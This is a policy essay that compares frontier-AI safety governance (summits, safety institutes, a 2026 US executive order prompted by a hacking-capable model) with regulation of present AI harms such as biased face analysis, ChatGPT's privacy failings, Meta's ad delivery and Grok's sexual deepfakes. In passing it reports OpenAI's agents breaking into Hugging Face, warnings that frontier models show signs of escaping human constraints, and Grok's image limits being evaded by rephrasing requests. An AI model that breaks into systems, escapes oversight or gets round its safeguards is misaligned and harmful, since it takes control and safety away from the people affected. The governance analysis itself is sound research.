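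That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

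An essay in a party journal commits the government to little, and it may be partly meant for foreign readers, since China wants a larger role in global AI governance. But the party also uses *Qiushi* to show officials which subjects the leadership takes seriously. The Chinese government could act on such a concern more easily than the US government could. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security before release, mainly to control political content. If it added tests for hacking or biological weapons, or stopped a company from releasing the weights of a model that failed them, that would be much stronger evidence of a change in course than anything it has published so far.

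Even if the concern is real, Western governance may not have caused it. The American and Chinese presidents had a dialogue on frontier AI on the table at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, "primarily because of Mythos", according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

### What the summits produced

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration that recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier models. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes that week. Britain's grew out of a task force that already had £100 million, so the summit mainly gave an existing body a permanent form and a public purpose.

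At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to link their AI safety institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November and has since run joint tests of models. Its members include Japan, Singapore, Kenya and Canada.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, covered AI's benefits as much as its dangers and did not produce the thresholds. Vice President JD Vance said there that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. The 2026 summit in New Delhi focused on economic development and wider access to AI.

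| Commitment | Money or staff | Law |
|---|---|---|
| British safety institute, 2023 | Yes | None requiring developers to cooperate |
| American safety institute, 2023 | Yes, but far less | None requiring developers to cooperate |
| International scientific report on AI safety, 2023 | Yes, and two editions by early 2026 | Not needed |
| Shared thresholds for severe risk, 2024 | No visible result | None |

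The governments therefore kept the promises that required experts and modest budgets, and made no visible progress on the one that might have led them to restrict a model. South Korea is a partial exception. In the year it hosted the summit, it opened an institute and passed an AI law with safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of compute. But its parliament had been debating AI bills for years, so hosting the summit may have affected the law's timing and content more than whether it passed.

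Britain has not passed a comparable law. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but no bill has followed. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks, and Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The compact has not yet required any government to act.

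### New names and smaller missions

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. Ministers told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But its work on frontier risk changed less than the new name suggests. It kept its money and staff, and continued to test models and look for ways humans might lose control of them.

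The American institute fared worse. Its first director left shortly after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). The institute had never had the power to limit developers, because its agreements with them were voluntary. In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million for it, the same ceiling as in 2024 (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). That spring, the administration dismissed a new director within days of his appointment, and unnamed officials said they hadn't been told he had the job.

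But the institute continued its technical work. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and that autumn Anthropic described its relationship with the institute as an ongoing partnership. The international network also continued, although in December 2025 it too removed "safety" from its name.

### Washington changes its mind

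On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden executive order that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Fifteen months later, his officials were discussing whether to review models before release.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026. That month Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed more security flaws with Mythos than it had in the previous 15 months combined, according to Bailey's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the big banks to warn them. On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei (Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026)). By early May the White House was drafting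 an executive order.

People involved at the time mostly cited Anthropic's Mythos model as the reason for the government's change of course. A Wall Street Journal report, *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, describes an April call on which Vance, alarmed partly by a White House briefing, told AI executives that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. In May, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the cyber risk "obviously is here now" (Milken Institute, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, 2026). He added that later models might bring biological or nuclear threats, and that the government needed to be able to test for those too. Even David Sacks, who had long dismissed such warnings, conceded that the hacking risks were "more on the real side" (Leicht and Phillips-Robins,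 *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026).

The order that followed dealt with hacking ability but not with biological weapons or loss of control, which had been at the centre of years of summits and safety frameworks. If that work had persuaded the administration, we would expect the order to have covered those risks too. The year 2025 is also a fairly good test of what the earlier governance could do by itself, because the frameworks, the institutes and the Seoul commitments all existed throughout it. The administration still spent much of that year removing Biden's rules and fighting state AI laws.

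### Did the shift begin before Mythos?

Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reports that the two officials questioned technology executives about the security of AI models a week before Anthropic released Mythos. Mythos could still have been the cause, despite the timing. This may well have been the call that the Journal described, and Amodei was on that call, so officials could have known about the model before the public did.

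Other signs of a shift predate Mythos. In February Brendan Steinhauser, a campaigner for AI safety, told the New York Times that the political mood had changed, "mostly because the capabilities are increasing" (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). If he was right, Mythos sped up a change that less dramatic models had started. *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal, likewise says that Mythos led the administration to "accelerate existing efforts" on AI policy.

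Politics probably also made it easier for officials to act on Mythos. Sacks left his post as the White House's chief AI official in March, and Wiles and Bessent took over much of his work. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI* also cites a Pew survey in which half of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But these political factors don't explain why officials concentrated on hacking or acted within weeks of Mythos's release.

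### The order shrinks

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that developers might have to prove new models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". That evening Wiles publicly distanced the White House from the idea. A Next Web article, *The White House is at war with itself*, describes a three-way fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials close to the industry.

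Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May and cancelled at the last minute, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, as Sacks had wanted. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference from the earlier text.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that Mythos barely changed the administration's overall approach, because the order kept model sharing voluntary and gave the government less time than the draft did. CSIS also doubts that the order will change how developers deal with the government, since the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. This was a fair reading at the time, but ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration had become willing to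 intervene when alarmed, though it was still unwilling to bind itself or the companies to a regular procedure.

### Did earlier institutions make a faster response possible?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute takes a position between the two. He argues that governance by executive order disappears when power changes hands, but that the technical work survives because national security needs don't depend on which party is in office. CAISI's record supports his case. It was reportedly testing Mythos by April, and it announced agreements with three more developers on 5 May, about a month after Anthropic revealed the model. A new agency would have struggled to hire testers in that time, let alone win the companies' trust. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration was having to "redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive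 order that allows voluntary federal vetting*), but CAISI, at least, was still operating.

Other agencies were less ready. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, had no access to Mythos two weeks after the announcement, although the NSA was already using it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under Trump (Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Bailey points out that the Pentagon had also made it harder for Anthropic to tell the government what was coming by blacklisting the company. The executive order let the NSA, rather than CAISI, decide which models qualify for review.

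The institutions built since 2023 probably made testing faster, but they did little to make policy faster or more consistent. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say CAISI has the government's deepest AI expertise, but they describe the overall response as ad hoc. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary when her department founded the institute, so he has some stake in its reputation.

Companies' earlier safety work may also have helped officials find out about Mythos in time, even if it was the model itself that changed their minds. Some of the companies that received Mythos early warned officials about the threat to critical infrastructure. A developer that didn't test for hacking might simply have released the model, and officials would have learned what it could do from the first attacks. Safety frameworks were meant to make such testing routine, although Anthropic's did not require the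 company to restrict Mythos.

The pattern recurred after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Until then the administration had concentrated on people using AI to hack. In October it set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which commissioned a report covering biosecurity and "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

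## Is the record of present-harm regulation stronger?

The best results of present-harm regulation are better documented than almost anything in frontier-risk governance, but its overall record is mixed. Regulators got OpenAI and Meta to change their products in ways that outsiders could check. But New York City has barely enforced its law on hiring software, and the European Union and Colorado postponed their main rules on high-risk AI. In both fields, companies changed most when outsiders could see what they had done and when ignoring the demand would have been expensive, while the type of harm seems to matter less.

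### Choosing the cases

Of the seven cases below, four appear to be successes: a public test of face-analysis software, Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, Meta's settlement over housing advertisements, and the limits on Grok's sexual images. The other three appear to be failures: New York City's hiring law, the EU's high-risk rules, and Colorado's AI law. The cases cover discrimination, privacy, and sexual deepfakes, and there is a public record of what companies or legislators did after each one.

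All seven cases are well known, which makes them a biased sample. If a regulator persuaded a small company to fix its software, or tried and gave up, few outsiders would have heard about it. These cases can help explain why regulation works or fails, but they can't show how often it works.

The four steps are the same as for frontier risk: adoption, compliance, changed conduct and, in place of reduced risk, reduced harm.

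### A public test of face-analysis software

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. All three products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named all three in February 2018, but no law required the companies to respond.

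Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for their paper *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Company | Named in the first study? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
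| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

The three named companies had all released new versions within about 190 days of receiving the results. They could not have trained their software on the test photographs, because the researchers had not shared them. Amazon and Kairos have no 2017 scores, so we can't compare the two groups' improvement. Amazon may have improved a great deal from an even worse start. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their new versions, so the study very likely at least sped up their work.

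The improvement was narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in guessing gender, the task researchers had publicly tested. It suggested that outside audits may lead companies to fix only what auditors measure. A US government study of 189 algorithms found that software for checking whether two photographs show the same person wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm.

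IBM's response also shows why independent measurement matters. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. While trying to reduce these errors, IBM later caused a different harm by building a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

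### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists concerns beyond the breach: OpenAI had poorly informed the people whose data it collected, it had no legal basis for using that data in training, and ChatGPT's answers contained false statements about people.

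In April, the Garante's *ChatGPT* set out the regulator's conditions for lifting the ban. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and offer a way to correct or delete false information. New users in Italy had to declare that they were adults. OpenAI also had to run a public information campaign by 15 May and put an age-verification system in place by 30 September.

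ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports the regulator's statement that OpenAI had given more information to people across Europe, and in some cases beyond it. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI expanded its privacy policy, added an online opt-out form, and applied many of the changes throughout Europe. Italy's order therefore also changed the product in countries that had not issued one.

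The order almost certainly caused these changes, or at least their timing. OpenAI had operated for four months without them, then made them within weeks of receiving the regulator's list, while it was losing access to a large market. But these were the items on the list that were easier to carry out. The regulator later found that OpenAI had no adequate system for checking users' ages and had not carried out the information campaign. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million for these and other violations.

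OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the case belonged to Ireland's regulator, which had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024. The ruling didn't clear OpenAI of the violations, but it meant the company paid nothing. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the decision as Europe's only final privacy-law action of its kind against generative AI.

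The temporary ban influenced OpenAI far more than the fine did. As with the order against Fable 5, the change in conduct is much clearer than the benefit to the public. An opt-out form helps only the people who find it, and a child can get past an age question by lying.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Advertisers on Facebook choose a broad audience, and Meta's algorithms then decide who within it sees each ad. In June 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that these algorithms discriminated by race and sex, among other characteristics, when delivering housing ads. Meta settled within a week. It paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

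The penalty was trivial for Meta, but the company also had to build a new delivery system and meet numerical targets. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the two sides had agreed on the targets and that a court would oversee compliance until 27 June 2026.

The targets depend on a measure called variance. For each group, Meta compares two shares: the group's share of all advertisements recently shown to the eligible audience, and its share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement. Variance is half the sum of the differences:

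variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose women account for 55 percent of the eligible total and men for 45 percent, but Meta shows a housing advertisement to women 70 percent of the time. The difference is 15 points for each group, so the variance is 15 percent. To remove the variance, Meta would have to move 15 percent of the showings from women to men.

Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of advertisements shown more than 1,000 times, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10 percent for 81 percent of them. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that from May to August 2024 Meta achieved 95.1 percent for sex and 85.5 percent for estimated race. Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It calculated the results from data that Meta had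 already aggregated, so it could confirm the arithmetic more easily than the underlying facts.

Outside researchers then tested the system without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs they used to test for differences by race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. The variance by sex was mostly small even without the system.

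This is the strongest evidence in either field that a measure changed what a company did, because the researchers could switch the measure on and off and compare the results. Nobody can do that with a safety framework.

The researchers also found that advertisements under the system reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and that advertisers paid 12 percent more for each person reached. In four of the six pairs they examined more closely, both groups saw less of the advertisement than before. Meta had made delivery more equal, partly by showing advertisements to fewer people, which does little to help someone looking for a flat. The researchers got better results by splitting the advertising budget between groups, so the loss came from Meta's design and was avoidable.

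The targets have loopholes, too. They count showings rather than people, so Meta could show an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman and still appear perfectly fair. They also give a tiny campaign the same weight as a huge one. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19 percent of campaigns, as the race target would allow, 79 percent of showings would fall outside the rule. They don't show that Meta did this.

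### Grok's sexual images

In January 2026 people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs and post the results on X. Ofcom, the British media regulator, and California's attorney general opened investigations, and several countries took action against the chatbot, some by blocking it. X announced new restrictions on 14 January. In *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, Mahima Kapoor (2026) attributes them to a global backlash. *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (The Express Tribune, 2026) notes that the announcement came after the California investigation and the blocks.

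X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into bikinis or similar clothing. It also stopped users from generating new images of real people in such clothing, but only where this was illegal. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* quotes the statement. The geographical limit suggests that the law influenced X's decision, because the public was also outraged in places where the images were legal. Still, regulators, politicians, app-store rules and bad publicity all put pressure on X in the same fortnight, so we cannot isolate the effect of any one of them the way we can with Italy's order.

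The restrictions also had gaps. Tests by The Verge, reported by TechSpot, found that free accounts in Britain could still undress pictures of real women, often just by rephrasing the request. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still carried such images. These may have been old images that X had failed to remove, so they don't prove that Grok was still making new ones, but they harm the women in them either way.

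Ofcom was still giving updates on its Grok investigation in October (Ofcom, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). In September it had warned platforms that they had only weeks to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, a duty that applies well beyond Grok (Ofcom, 2026). X made its fastest change in the first days of the investigation, before it had received a penalty, and may have hoped to avoid one.

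### New York City's hiring law

In 2021, New York City passed the first American law requiring bias audits of hiring software, and it began enforcing the law in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

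The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 20 percent of women and 25 percent of men, women have an "impact ratio" of 20/25, or 0.8. The employer has to publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found 18 audits, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count,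 or is breaking the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

The city did not do much better than the students, despite its legal powers. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished.

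Small fines don't fully explain the failure. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) lists fines from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation. A year of use could therefore cost an employer up to 500 + 364 × 1,500 = $546,500, far more than an audit. An employer can ignore a fine of that size only if it doesn't expect the city to notice the violations.

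Even the audits that employers publish may reveal little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also leave out some of their historical data if they disclose that they did so. The law has led to some audits, but there is hardly any evidence that it has changed whom employers hire.

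### Broad laws that keep moving

The EU's AI Act sets much more ambitious rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Companies will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of the duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

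Colorado passed its law in May 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, after pressure from industry and misgivings from the governor. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that drops the general duty of care and is due to start in January 2027.

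As of December 2026, neither the EU's main high-risk duties nor Colorado's replacement law applied. Some companies will have prepared anyway, and an employer that tested its software in 2025 because of the original deadlines may have fixed a real problem. But the delays also put companies that prepared early at a disadvantage to those that waited.

The EU's AI Act suggests that documented harms are not always easier to regulate. Its duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which include managing catastrophic risk, took effect on schedule in August 2025. An agreement in May 2026 delayed its high-risk rules, which include the duties aimed at discrimination. One likely reason for the difference is that the duties on developers apply to a handful of companies with large legal departments, while the high-risk rules apply to thousands of businesses, many of which only bought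 the software. The same agreement also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, a much narrower rule that is easier to understand.

### Pledges, disclosure duties and orders

It is fairer to compare present-harm regulation with catastrophic-risk measures of the same kind. Comparing a court order against Meta with a pledge made at the White House would make present-harm regulation look better than it is.

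Among voluntary pledges on present harms, the AI Elections Accord of February 2024 most closely matches the White House commitments. Its signatories promised to combat realistic fakes of candidates and officials, as well as false information about how to vote, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. At least ten of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments also signed the accord.

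The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed how the accord's 27 signatories reported on its eight promises. Companies could report in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, on the accord's website or in response to a request from the Brennan Center. About 85 percent sent the senator some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two channels. In their reports, companies addressed an average of 66 percent of the promises. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific mechanism.

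That 66 percent is not comparable with the average of 53 percent for the White House commitments. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) measured whether companies addressed a promise at all and accepted their claims as truthful, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had kept each promise. The lack of a decisive deepfake in 2024 doesn't prove that the accord worked, just as the lack of an AI catastrophe doesn't prove that safety frameworks work. The accord and the White House commitments were both vague, and both led to patchy reporting and little evidence of an effect.

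Frontier-risk governance may have the better record on disclosure duties. California knows which few companies SB 53 covers, and the leading ones have published frameworks, whereas New York City doesn't know which employers use hiring software. But SB 53 mostly required what developers already did, while the city required employers to buy an audit and publish results that might help someone sue them.

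Compulsory orders seem to have similar effects in both fields. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of Italy's order, Meta rebuilt part of its advertising system, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours. The table lists all these cases by step.

| Measure | Adoption | Compliance | Changed conduct | Less harm or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 companies | About half documented | Little clear evidence | Unknown |
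| Elections accord | 27 companies | Partial, by companies' own accounts | Little clear evidence | Unknown |
| Public test of face-analysis software | No rule to adopt | No rule to follow | Yes, within months | Fewer errors on the task tested |
| New York City's hiring law | In force since 2023 | Low, or impossible to tell | Some audits, little else | Unknown |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frameworks published, the rest unclear | Probably more publishing | Unknown |
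| Italy's ChatGPT order | 2023 | Partial | Yes, within weeks | Not measured |
| Meta's housing settlement | 2022 | Targets met in 2024 | Yes, confirmed by outside tests | Less skewed delivery, but fewer people reached |
| Limits on Grok's images | Announced by X in January 2026 | Leaky | Yes, in part | Harmful images still available |
| Order against Fable 5 | June 2026 | Full | Yes, within hours | Doubtful |
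| EU high-risk rules and Colorado's law | Passed, then delayed | Main duties not yet due | Some preparation at most | None yet visible |

The last column is weak for both fields. Only the face-analysis test and Meta's settlement have a measured improvement in something close to the harm itself, and both improvements had serious limits.

### Does legal force explain the difference?

One explanation for this pattern is that companies change their conduct when a measure has legal force and a checkable outcome, whatever kind of harm it addresses. We call an outcome checkable if an outsider can tell which companies a rule covers and whether they have complied, without relying on the companies' word. Without a fixed definition, we could apply the term afterwards to whichever measures worked.

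Meta provides the best test because it has handled similar problems under different conditions. In 2019 it settled an earlier case with the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, and restricted how advertisers could choose their audiences. According to Imana and colleagues, researchers later found that the audience tools were still biased. The 2019 settlement was legally binding but set no target for who actually saw the advertisements. The 2022 settlement set such a target, and the bias in housing advertisements fell.

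Meta also voluntarily extended the new system to job and credit advertisements, where no court could enforce a target. Imana and colleagues ran the same hair product advertisement under different labels and measured what share of its delivery went to Black users.

| Label on the advertisement | Share shown to Black users |
|---|---|
| None, so the system was off | 60–65% |
| Job or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |
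| Housing (legally required) | 43–44% |

The researchers estimated that a neutral result would have been about 42 percent. The company, software and advertisement were the same, but the legally required version removed nearly all of the skew and the voluntary version removed only a little. This is good evidence that legal force mattered, though it comes from one advertisement and three repetitions. Meta may also have had technical reasons for the difference, but it is hard to think of one that would apply to jobs and credit and not to housing.

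New York City's law has legal force, but outsiders can't tell whom it covers. Under SB 53, outsiders can check whether a developer has published a framework much more easily than whether the developer follows it.

The face-analysis test fits the explanation less well. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii faced no legal penalty, yet they changed faster than many companies do under a law. The outcome was checkable, and the researchers named several competitors at once, so no company could assume that its customers would overlook a bad score. It also helped that the companies wanted accurate software. The fix cut their overall error rates by 6 to 8 percentage points, which made the product better for paying customers.

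Legal force therefore isn't always necessary. It matters most when a company would lose money by complying, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5. More accurately, companies change when others can see whether they have complied, and when refusing would cost them more than complying. A court order can make refusal expensive, but bad publicity can be enough if the fix is cheap.

This also explains much of the frontier record. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a fixed date was checkable and cheap, and most signatories kept it even though there was no legal penalty for breaking it. Anthropic's old promise to pause did not last. It could have cost the company a lot of money, had no legal force, and depended on the company's own tests. Both promises addressed the same harm, so the harm can't explain why one held better than the other.

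### The case against this comparison

The table has only ten rows. If a binding order with a checkable outcome changed conduct only half the time, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three such orders succeeded. The three orders also differ in so many other ways, including the country, the company and the politics, that we could probably find another explanation that fits them equally well.

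The best-known cases are also a poor guide to the usual result. People remember the face-analysis study because the companies responded, and New York City's law because so few employers did. *AI auditing* (2024), a survey of audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, found that only a subset of them led to the accountability their authors wanted. If most public tests of AI products achieve nothing, the face-analysis study probably succeeded more because of its authors, its timing or the companies it named than because public testing is effective.

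A defender of frontier-risk governance can object that any comparison of evidence favors present-harm regulation because its effects are easier to measure, not because they are larger. Researchers can count how often a system misclassifies faces, and they can buy advertisements for $20 each and see who gets them, but they can't count the pathogens that an amateur did not make. Safeguards against biological weapons might have prevented far more harm than Meta's new system did, and the table would still list their effect as unknown.

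This is a strong objection to any claim that present-harm regulation has done more good. It is weaker against claims about conduct, because outsiders can also check much of what frontier developers do, such as how long a safeguard withstands attack or whether a model was released before its safety report. Where outsiders can't check, it is often because the companies and governments chose to keep the information secret. Meta's delivery algorithm was secret too, but researchers found a way to test it from outside.

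The orders also made very different demands. OpenAI added notices and forms to get back into Italy, and Meta passed much of the cost of its settlement on to advertisers. Neither company had to give up its best product. A frontier developer that pauses training might fall behind permanently, so Meta's compliance with a court over housing advertisements is limited evidence that a similar order could make a developer stop training. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is better evidence, but it lasted less than three weeks.

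Present-harm regulators have also had far more time. Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968, and the Justice Department had decades of cases behind it when it sued Meta. Even so, the first settlement over Facebook's housing advertisements failed to remove the bias, and the Justice Department and Meta did not agree on a numerical target that Meta had to meet until 2023. Most measures against catastrophic AI risk have existed for less time than it took to get that agreement.
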